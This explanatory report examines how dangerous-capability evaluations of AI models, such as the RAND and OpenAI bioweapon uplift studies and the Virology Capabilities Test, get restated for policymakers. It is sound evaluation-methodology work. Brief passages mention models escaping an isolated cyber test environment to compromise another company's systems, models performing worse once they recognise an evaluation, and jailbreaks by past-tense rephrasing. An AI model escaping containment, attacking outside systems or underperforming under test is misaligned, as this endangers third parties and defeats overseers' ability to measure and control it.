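# Turning dangerous capability evaluation results into claims for policymakers

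## What capability evaluations measure and what officials ask of them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Governments are most interested in evaluations of biology, chemistry and computer security, because abilities in those fields could cause large-scale harm. Both the companies that develop the models and government bodies run these tests before a release. The government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, reports that companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results.

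Few ministers or legislators see the test itself. Most see a restatement, which is any later version of the result written for officials or the public, such as a summary, press release, briefing or line in a speech. Guidance for evaluators gives little help with writing restatements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published a best-practice guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers the choice of questions, settings, record-keeping and debugging, but places the interpretation of results out of scope.

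### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the question set, a fixed list of questions that software, or often another AI model, marks automatically. A result (invented, like the others below) might read: "Model A answered 62 of 100 multiple-choice questions on laboratory virology correctly." This result describes only the model's performance on those 100 questions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that such a score supports a prediction about further questions from the same set, but that real tasks do not come from the set. Multiple choice also lets a model reach the right letter by a shortcut, and a model will score higher on questions that were in its training data than on new ones.

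In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and works through a series of steps towards an end that the evaluator can check. An evaluator might report, "With a fixed computing budget, Model A completed 7 of 20 exercises on a simulated network in at least one of five attempts." Counting a success in any of five attempts can greatly raise the reported rate. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so an evaluator could truthfully report either 20% or 67% for the same model on the same exercise.

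Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. An uplift study measures it by comparing people who have access to the model with people who do not. The research organisation RAND and the developer OpenAI both did this in 2024 for planning biological attacks. A result might read: "Twenty volunteers with Model A scored 0.8 points higher out of 10 on a written laboratory plan than twenty with the internet alone (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.9)." The interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, so in this example the model might have lowered scores slightly or raised them considerably.

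In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model without fixed questions and adapt to what they find, which lets them notice things that nobody thought to put in a question set. "Six of eight virologists who spent two days with Model A judged that it could correct a beginner's mistakes" is a result of this kind, and it reports the opinions of eight people. Bengio and colleagues note that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome considerably. "Red-teaming" also refers to attempts to break through a model's protections, which is different from judging how much the model knows.

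### From a score to harm

Officials care about harm, and inferring harm from a test score takes four steps. The score must reflect an ability, the ability must help a particular actor, that help must lead to a successful attack, and the attack must cause damage. Each step needs its own evidence.

Inferring a model's ability from its score is the step evaluators disagree about most. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that scores reflect the test environment as well as the model's ability, so they can overstate or understate that ability. A model may fail because a tool in the test broke, or pass because the test was less messy than real conditions.

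Whether an AI model's ability helps someone depends on who that person is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff the actor already has. A model can add rungs, but a professional virologist may already have those rungs, and a beginner may still lack ten others. Whether the added rungs lead to a successful attack depends on rungs that a model cannot supply, such as biological materials or a working laboratory. The height of the gate indicates only how hard the harm is to bring about, not how much damage it would do.

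A threat model fills in this chain for one case by specifying who would cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources. Questions about marginal risk, the risk that an AI model adds to what existing tools and information make possible, have no definite answer without a threat model.

The four kinds of test stop at different points.

| Kind of test | Furthest link it reaches | What it leaves open |
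|---|---|---|
| Question set | Ability, for knowledge of the kind in the questions | Whether anyone does better with that knowledge to hand |
| Agent task | Ability to carry out steps in a test environment | Whether the steps work against real targets, and for whom |
| Uplift study | Help, for people like the participants on the study's task | Whether the help is enough to complete an attack |
| Expert red-teaming | Ability, plus an informed opinion about help | Whether measurements would bear the opinion out |

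None of these evaluations is meant to go as far as an actual attack. Testing some dangerous abilities directly would mean prompting a model to do dangerous work, as Bengio and colleagues observe, so evaluators often use stand-ins. In computer security, though, a test can still come close to a real attack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had found a way out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS treats this as a case of models climbing much of the ladder on their own. The incident is strong evidence about attacks, of a kind that no score on the evaluation would have provided.

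Suppose an official thinks that each of the four steps from score to damage has a 70% chance of holding, provided the previous step holds. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Someone who infers damage directly from the score is treating that 24% chance as close to certain.

### The conditions that fix a result's meaning

Two evaluators can test "Model A" and get different numbers without either making a mistake. Five conditions usually account for the difference.

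Developers update models without changing their names, and the same underlying model may have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to record the version, the provider and all relevant settings.

What a test measures also depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits that restrict what users can get from a model. A test with safeguards off measures what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them, while a test with safeguards on measures what a user can get despite them. In the second case, the result also depends on how hard the tester tried to bypass them. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got past a model's safety training simply by rephrasing a harmful request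 in the past tense.

Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. It can affect a result more than any other factor. Barnett and Thiergart describe a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. That case is extreme, but *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) finds more generally that minor changes to prompts, tools or computing budget can reverse a reported result. There is also no single right amount of elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute notes that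 the people who might misuse a model vary widely in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A score that experts reached after weeks of tuning may be a poor guide to what a beginner would get out of the model in an evening.

The meaning of a result also depends on the comparison group. For a question set, this is the human baseline, the score of people on the same test. Model A's 62% is impressive if specialists average 40%, but not if they average 90%. An uplift study measures the difference between groups, and volunteers with Model A may do far better than volunteers with nothing but barely better than volunteers with last year's model. Some companies measure marginal risk against the models already on the market. If every developer does this, each release can look like a small step while the total risk keeps growing.

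The last condition is the date of the evaluation. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. An old result remains true of the model tested, but it may provide very little information about the models people are using by the time a committee reads it.

### What officials have to decide

An official reading a result must decide by a deadline whether to act, and often a law or policy sets the test to apply. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, follows this pattern. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must analyse each risk to determine whether it is acceptable. The text of the code, as reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires them to complete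 a full assessment before the model goes on the market and to describe in advance the risk tiers at which they would add protections.

Officials tend to ask evaluators "Is it dangerous?" and "Has it crossed the line?" Both questions are reasonable, since a decision such as whether to ban a model is yes or no, but neither can be answered from a test alone. The first is about the far end of the chain, where the evidence is thinnest. The second is about a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. These thresholds are often described in words, for instance that a model could give meaningful help to a novice, so somebody has to judge, separately from the measurement, whether a particular score amounts to "meaningful help".

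Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face between acting early, which may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data, which may leave people exposed. Officials also have trouble checking the results they receive. Developers often do not publish how their models performed on internal tests, so an official who has to act on a headline figure may be unable to find out what conditions produced it.

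### Four ways a restatement goes wrong

Under this pressure results get shorter and firmer. Most of the damage takes one of four forms, and Model A can illustrate each.

The most common error is a *dropped condition*. "Model A completed 7 of 20 exercises on a simulated network in at least one of five attempts" becomes "Model A can carry out a third of network attacks", which omits the simulation and the five attempts. Dropping a condition can also understate a model's ability. A low score with safeguards on becomes a statement that the model lacks the ability, when the safeguards may have kept the model from using it.

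A *skipped link* occurs when someone moves a claim along the chain without evidence, even if they keep all its conditions. For example, they might turn the 62 correct answers on virology into "Model A could help terrorists make a virus", which jumps from a score to an attack. People do the same with harmless uses of AI. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, companies that deploy agents tend to take a high benchmark score as a sign that the agent is ready for use.

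The third error is treating a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. The uplift study of Model A did not find a statistically significant difference, and a press officer writes that the model gives no uplift. Yet the interval reached 1.9 points out of 10, so the study could not exclude a substantial effect. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use, which further complicates the interpretation of such results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to research on systems that change their behaviour once they recognise an evaluation. In experiments, some models have performed worse on tests than in other settings.

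A null result can be informative if the study is large enough. With 4,000 volunteers instead of 40, the interval would be about ten times narrower, and a difference near zero would then be good evidence that Model A adds little for those people on that task. The restatement often leaves out the study's size, even though the strength of the evidence depends on it.

Finally, a study of Model A in March turns into an undated finding about what AI in general can or cannot do. If the result was reassuring, people may still rely on it long after better models have arrived. If it was alarming and came from the strongest system, readers may assume that every chatbot on the market has the same ability.

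One sentence can easily combine these errors. For example, "AI does not help terrorists", as a summary of the results from the forty volunteers, omits the comparison with the internet, applies a finding about volunteers' written plans to the conduct of terrorists, treats an inconclusive difference as zero, and generalizes from Model A to AI as a whole.

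## The 2024 RAND and OpenAI studies of chatbots and biological attack planning

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI published, within a week of each other, experiments on whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack more than the internet alone does. RAND reported no significant difference, and OpenAI reported a small gain that was not statistically significant. Earlier public evidence had mostly consisted of alarming answers that researchers had elicited from models, with little evidence of whether a search engine would have found the same material. Policymakers soon had short versions of both studies.

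### RAND's planning exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest assigned twelve three-person teams, called cells, to play malicious groups planning an attack. Four scenarios set the group's aims, target and resources. The groups included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two also had a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI model behind chatbots). One used LLM A and the other used LLM B, two models from summer 2023 that RAND did not name. Each cell had seven weeks to write an operational plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

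Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work. A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets a viability of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

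| Access | Mean viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 cells) | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A (4 cells) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B (4 cells) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Either model (8 cells) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.64, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

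Twelve plans is a very small sample, though. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the models might have made plans clearly worse or improved them by most of a point. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0, which matches the smallest observed difference that would have counted as statistically significant. If the true effect had been exactly 1.0, the observed difference would have fallen below that threshold about half the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Reaching 80% power with this sample would have required a true effect of about 1.4 points.

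The models' safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the cells that had it fell back on Google and later complained about the refusals. RAND gave the cells guidance on jailbreaking (wording requests to get around a model's refusals), but it did not test a model without safeguards or one trained further for the task.

No plan was good enough to count as satisfactory, with or without a model. Mouton and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the models made no visible difference: the participants may have lacked the expertise of real attackers, the study's design may have held them back, or planning such an attack may simply be very hard. They concede that either of the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. History fits the third, since only 36 of the 209,706 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database involved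 a biological weapon. (That is about 0.017%. The report misprints it as 0.0001%.)

RAND also ran three extra cells, all with access to a model and all on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or of language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the fifteen. The other was a team of skilled jailbreakers, added after the ordinary cells had struggled to get help from the models. Its plan got the highest score, 5.24. According to the chat logs, the team had read the academic literature diligently and relied little on the model, so its score is not good evidence that skilled prompting makes a model dangerous. The experts also scored its plan without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND concluded that a cell's membership probably mattered more than its access to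 a model. This variation between teams also makes a modest effect of the model hard to detect.

### RAND's restatements, from "remains to be seen" to "not capable"

RAND published an interim report in October 2023, before it had a comparison to offer. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, models could generate concerning text, and their effect on real operations was a subject for future research. RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a newsletter for policy readers, reported that models could produce outputs that might assist an attacker, but that it remained to be seen whether these added anything to the harmful information already online. The Guardian's headline on the report, that AI chatbots could help plan bioweapon attacks, included the first point but omitted the second, the question of marginal risk.

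The final report in January moved the emphasis the other way. In its first key finding, the researchers report no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. They also make a stronger claim, that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond [the models'] capability frontier as assistive tools". A null result from a small study cannot establish that limit on what the models can do, so some of the overstatement began in the report itself.

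The same report also supports a more careful summary. Mouton and colleagues write that they did not measure the gap between the models' abilities and the knowledge an attack planner would need. The size of that gap matters to officials because a small one might close within a year, with the next generation of models, while a large one would leave more time to prepare. The researchers also write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

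These qualifications mostly disappeared as the text got shorter. RAND's abstract reported no measurable change in the risk of an attack, which keeps the word "measurable" but applies it to risk instead of the quality of written plans. In its newsletter on the day of publication, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND told policy readers that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack".

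The study does not support the phrase "not capable of helping". The interval is compatible with a real improvement in the plans, and some participants reported getting help. One cell with LLM A said the model saved time, though it offered nothing beyond the literature, and one with LLM B said it got the information it needed, although its plan then scored badly. The newsletter did limit the claim to existing models and add that research should continue. But a reader who remembered only the main sentence would have thought that RAND had tested for an ability and established that it was absent.

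The news site DailyAI gave the title of RAND's report as "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack", which is not the report's title. It said ChatGPT would not tell readers anything they could not already Google, although RAND had not said whether ChatGPT was one of the models it tested. The article also quoted Mouton's warning that the failure of current models did not mean later ones would also fail.

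He was right to add it. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published on the last day of 2025, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may have created a false sense of security. Their conclusion is about much newer models and does not invalidate the 2024 measurements, but anyone who still repeats the newsletter's sentence without its date would contradict RAND's later publication.

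### OpenAI's hundred participants

The experiment in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was larger than RAND's and much shorter. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people chosen at random could use only the internet, and the other 25 could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time.

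Each participant worked alone on five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. The tasks followed the stages of an attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. The main measure was accuracy, scored from 1 to 10 based on whether an answer contained all the key steps.

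Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness, a measure of how much of the necessary detail the answers contained, was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students, though OpenAI suspected that this was partly due to the length of the model's answers. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster and no more inventive than those without it, and they found the tasks about as difficult.

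The gap between 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students could come from the experts' greater expertise, from their model's lack of safeguards, or from both. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from their results.

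OpenAI summarised these results by saying that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy", and added that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. "Biological threat creation accuracy" refers to scores for written answers, but it is easy to misread as success at making a weapon. OpenAI explained further down that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that it had not tested whether anyone could physically make one.

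### The dispute over the Bonferroni correction

OpenAI called its differences insignificant after applying a Bonferroni correction, an adjustment for running many tests at once. Suppose a researcher tests a useless model on ten unrelated tasks and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a success. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in ten tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must now be below 0.005. This lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but the researcher will miss more real effects, such as a task on which the model did help but the p-value was 0.02.

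OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI does not say what number it divided the significance threshold by, but if it was 50, a difference would have needed a p-value below 0.001.

However, OpenAI says in footnote C that if it had looked only at total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The footnote is attached to a sentence about both groups, and OpenAI does not specify which one it means.

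Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, took it to refer to the experts' gain of 0.88 and argued that OpenAI had misanalysed its own data. In his view, the correction is for researchers who make many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI, he argued, had one obvious question from the start, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and answering it takes a single test that needs no correction. He called the error p-hacking in reverse. P-hacking means trying many tests until a weak result looks significant, whereas he thought OpenAI had made a significant result look weak, he guessed by accident.

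Marcus is right that a single test chosen in advance would need no correction, but OpenAI lists five measures and does not say that it chose total accuracy as the main one before the results came in. Choosing accuracy afterwards because it showed the largest gain for experts would be a mild form of the cherry-picking that the correction is meant to prevent. Marcus seems to accept that new data are needed, because he ends by asking for a larger study of experts with one preregistered test, meaning one that the researchers commit to publicly before they begin.

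Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. In an analysis that counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10, the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. Marcus compares this to five coin flips all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the five results are not independent, because the same 50 people did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. Marcus also notes that on one task, four of 25 experts reached the mark with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it, which could be read as a fourfold increase in success. But if the model made no difference and those five experts were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

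He also complains that OpenAI did not name its statistical test, but the appendix identifies it as a one-sided t-test, which looks only for improvement. A one-sided test reaches significance with a smaller gain than the more usual two-sided test, so its effect is opposite to that of the Bonferroni correction. If footnote C relies on the same test, its "significant" result met a fairly lenient standard.

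OpenAI had already conceded part of Marcus's case. It wrote that standard statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, while in tests of dangerous capabilities a false negative may do far more harm. The study was meant as a "tripwire", an early warning that a model needs closer examination. A false alarm would lead to some unnecessary testing, whereas a missed effect could mean releasing a dangerous model without adequate protections. This difference in harm is a reason to set a looser threshold than the usual 0.05, perhaps 0.2, and accept more false alarms, but OpenAI started from 0.05 and made it stricter.

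### The smallest effect that 25 people per arm could detect

OpenAI also acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect "only very large effect sizes". It is possible to work out roughly how large. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest true difference that a study will usually detect is about

(z₁ + z₂) × √(2/*n*) standard deviations,

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ on the desired power. With 25 people per arm, √(2/25) is 0.283. For a one-sided test at 0.05 with 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842, so the smallest detectable difference is about 0.70 standard deviations. If OpenAI corrected for 50 comparisons, z₁ rises to 3.09 and the smallest detectable difference to about 1.11 standard deviations.

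If scores on a single task had a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumed figure, for illustration), the study could reliably detect a gain of 1.4 points on one task without the correction, and 2.2 points with it. The experts' average gain was 0.88 points. So even if GPT-4 really raised experts' scores by that much on every task, OpenAI's task-by-task tests would usually have missed it, and their failure to detect a gain is weak evidence that there was none.

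An average over all five tasks varies less than a score on one task, because luck on individual tasks partly cancels out. If the standard deviation of a person's average score were 1.2 points instead of 2, the smallest detectable gain would fall to about 0.84, just below the experts' gain. This is probably why footnote C and the main text disagree. The students' gain of 0.25 would still be too small to detect without roughly 285 people per arm.

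Under the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain runs from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. The observed gain of 0.88 points is the best single estimate, but the true gain could be nearly twice as high, so the result does not support the "at most" in "at most a mild uplift".

It is also unclear how large a gain in points would be dangerous. OpenAI used 8 out of 10 as a rough threshold for concern, but said it did not know what level of increased access to information would be dangerous. A one-point gain from 4 to 5 might make no practical difference, while the same gain near the top of the scale might be enough to complete a workable protocol. A larger study would measure the gain more precisely, but would not show whether a gain of that size is dangerous.

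Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that both studies' conclusions might be overstated, because RAND had tested whether people could write a plan and OpenAI had tested whether they could find information, but neither had tested whether anyone could create or use a biological weapon. He also pointed out that with many more participants the same differences in score could have been statistically significant. But he oversimplified the results when he wrote that both studies had concluded that access to a chatbot gave users no edge. OpenAI had reported a gain and said that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats.

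### "At most a mild uplift" in other people's words

Within days there were several versions of OpenAI's result. Bloomberg, in a passage Marcus quotes, wrote that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), a Semafor article, used the same phrase. OpenAI had found a slight gain in marks on a written task. Both outlets reported this as a slight risk, and Semafor's headline presented it as a slight change in how easy it is to make a weapon, which skips several of the steps between a test score and harm.

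Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* reported the experts' gain as "an 8.8% increase in accuracy in creating a bioweapon". The gain was 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and its size as a percentage depends on the starting score; from 5 points, it would be an increase of nearly 18%. Gizmodo also wrote that participants had the research version of GPT-4, but only the experts in the GPT-4 arm did. Readers therefore could not tell that the students' smaller gain came from a model with its safeguards on. The article did include OpenAI's caution that information alone does not make a weapon.

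The most reassuring version was *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which described GPT-4 as posing "negligible additional risk" and being no riskier than online search. The article reported all four gains correctly and noted that they were not significant, but it treated the lack of significance as evidence that the gains were zero. It concluded that the model provided no more information than a user could find by searching the web. Someone who read only the headline would not know that the experts' average had risen by almost a point.

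In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), a US government weapons laboratory, presented the same finding as a reason for concern when it announced that it would work with OpenAI on a new evaluation involving practical laboratory tasks. As background, it said that earlier evaluations had found that "ChatGPT-4 provided a mild uplift in providing information" that could lead to biological threats. It omitted the words "at most" and did not mention statistical significance. It did say that the tasks were written and that the model had handled only text, two conditions that most journalists had left out.

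Of these versions, Los Alamos's is closest to the data. The best estimate was a gain, and "mild" is a fair word for it if one accepts that nobody knows what size of gain would matter. Los Alamos should still have said that the result was uncertain. "Negligible" is furthest from the data, because it describes risk, which OpenAI did not measure, and is based on a test that would probably have missed a moderate effect. Each wording also suited its writer's argument. DeepLearning.AI was criticising "AI alarmists", and Los Alamos was explaining why a further study was worth doing.

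### The NTIA report on open model weights

By then the US government was preparing a decision that this evidence could inform. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models, which are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Users can also remove its safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, gathered 332 public comments and published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

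NTIA's *Public Safety*, the chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, states flatly that no current models, open or closed, "offer uplift on these tasks relative to open source information resources on the Internet". The tasks concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. RAND had tested two unnamed models, about a year old by then, on biological planning only, and had found no significant difference with twelve cells. OpenAI had observed a gain. Even together, these results don't support a claim about every model and all four kinds of weapon.

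The sentence's note doesn't support it. The note mentions a possible counterexample, Google's AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA cites the RAND study five times and never cites OpenAI's study. One of the RAND citations is for the statement that it "remains unclear" how the weapons-related information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models or search engines. So NTIA describes the comparison with the internet as unclear, then treats it as settled within a few paragraphs.

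OpenAI's study would have been especially useful here. An important worry about open weights is that people will remove the safeguards, and RAND had tested only models that still had theirs. OpenAI's experts had used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, which is a reasonable stand-in for a capable open model stripped of its safeguards. This group also showed the larger gain. One inconclusive study of a closed model would not have justified restrictions, but it would have made the claim that "no current models offer uplift" hard to defend.

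NTIA's *Recommendations* rests on a more careful reading of the evidence. It says there was not enough evidence on marginal risk, measured against closed models and other existing technologies, to conclude either that restrictions on weights were currently appropriate or that they would never be appropriate in the future. Studies like RAND's can support this conclusion, because a null result with a wide interval is a poor reason either to ban something or to promise never to ban it.

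In practice, though, NTIA did not treat the two sides equally. Developers could go on publishing weights while the government looked for evidence, and NTIA wrote that restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk". It argued that a ban would hinder evidence gathering, because researchers learn about open models by using them. Waiting is risky because published weights cannot be recalled, and NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arise only after a dangerous model had been developed or released.

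To reduce that danger, NTIA proposed a scheme in three steps. First, the government would collect evidence from its own research, outside studies and audits, including tests of leading closed models, whose abilities suggest what open models may later do. Second, it would compare indicators of each risk with thresholds set beforehand. Third, if an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider acting, for example by restricting access to models or controlling physical materials. For biological weapons, one indicator might be the result of an uplift study with the best closed model available. The government would then have to decide how large a gain should trigger a response, a question OpenAI had been unable to answer. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks.

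The agency's own announcements gave different impressions of this position. Its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) accurately said that the report recommended monitoring for risks without restricting the weights of currently available systems, but it left out how uncertain the evidence was. Its press release (NTIA, 2024), titled "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", described the recommendations as embracing openness. The release also mentioned active monitoring, but a busy reader could easily have thought the report endorsed open weights because they had been found safe.

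Federal policy then moved further towards openness. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration called on the government to encourage open-weight models, but left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. It also assigned CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks, which kept part of NTIA's first step in place.

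## The Virology Capabilities Test and claims that AI outperforms human experts

RAND and OpenAI had compared people with and without access to a chatbot. In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which compares models directly with expert virologists. OpenAI's model o3 got 43.8% of the questions right, while the virologists averaged 22.1%. By the end of the year a witness had told the US Congress that some models outperform expert virologists. In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies made a similar claim in a letter to legislators.

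Almost everything officials heard about the test depends on who the experts in its human baseline were, which questions they answered and how hard those questions were.

### How SecureBio built the test

Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged almost six. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing the other's identity. SecureBio also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test leaves out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that SecureBio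 judged too hazardous to include.

For the baseline, virologists answered sets of questions tailored to the fields in which they said they were most competent. They could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the test. They had not written or reviewed the questions they were given, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. The tailoring favored the virologists, since a specialist in one family of viruses did not lose marks for knowing little about another, while the models had to answer every question.

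In the format SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

All-or-nothing marking also widens the gap between two good performers. Suppose a question has seven statements, and someone judges each independently with the same accuracy. An expert who is right about 81% of statements would get the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.81⁷), while a model that is right about 89% of statements would do so about 44% of the time. Real questions don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the example shows why scores of 43.8% and 22.1% don't mean that o3 knows twice as much virology as an expert.

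### What "outperforms 94% of experts" means

The two headline averages come from different sets of questions, because o3 answered the whole test and each expert answered only part of it. SecureBio's other figure, that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, is a fairer comparison because SecureBio compared each expert's score with o3's score on the same questions.

That percentage shows what share of the experts o3 beat, but not how far ahead it was or how much the experts' scores varied. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% overall, 11 points above the experts' average, but ranked only in the 75th percentile, meaning that about a quarter of the virologists did at least as well as Claude on their own subjects.

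A percentile from a small group is also imprecise. SecureBio's announcement does not give the number of people who took the baseline. If there were 50, 94% would be 47 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar virologists whom o3 would outperform would be about 83% to 99%. Each person would count for two percentage points, so the difference between the 94th percentile and the 95th, where Hendrycks and Hiscott put o3, would be too small to matter. The interval applies to virologists in general only if the participants were typical of them, and volunteers whom SecureBio met at a conference or by email may not have been.

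The participants described as "PhD-level virologists" either had a doctorate in virology or were still working on one, according to eWeek, a technology news site. A legislator may take the term to mean a senior scientist.

The experts averaged only 22.1% on questions about their own specialities, partly because of how SecureBio chose the questions. Contributors drew on awkward problems from their own experiments, and the filter then removed whatever a web search could solve, so internet access was bound to be less useful than in the experts' ordinary work. A test made this way is good at finding the limits of what an individual knows, but it is a poor guide to how often virologists solve the problems they usually meet, especially as they can normally ask a colleague.

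Other biology tests gave a less dramatic picture at the time. Hendrycks and Hiscott list three of them alongside the VCT:

| Test | Experts' average | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) |
| WMDP (knowledge relevant to weapons) | 60% | about 87% (o1) |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 79% | 78% (o3) |
| BioLP-bench (laboratory protocols, harder) | 38% | 34% (o4-mini) |

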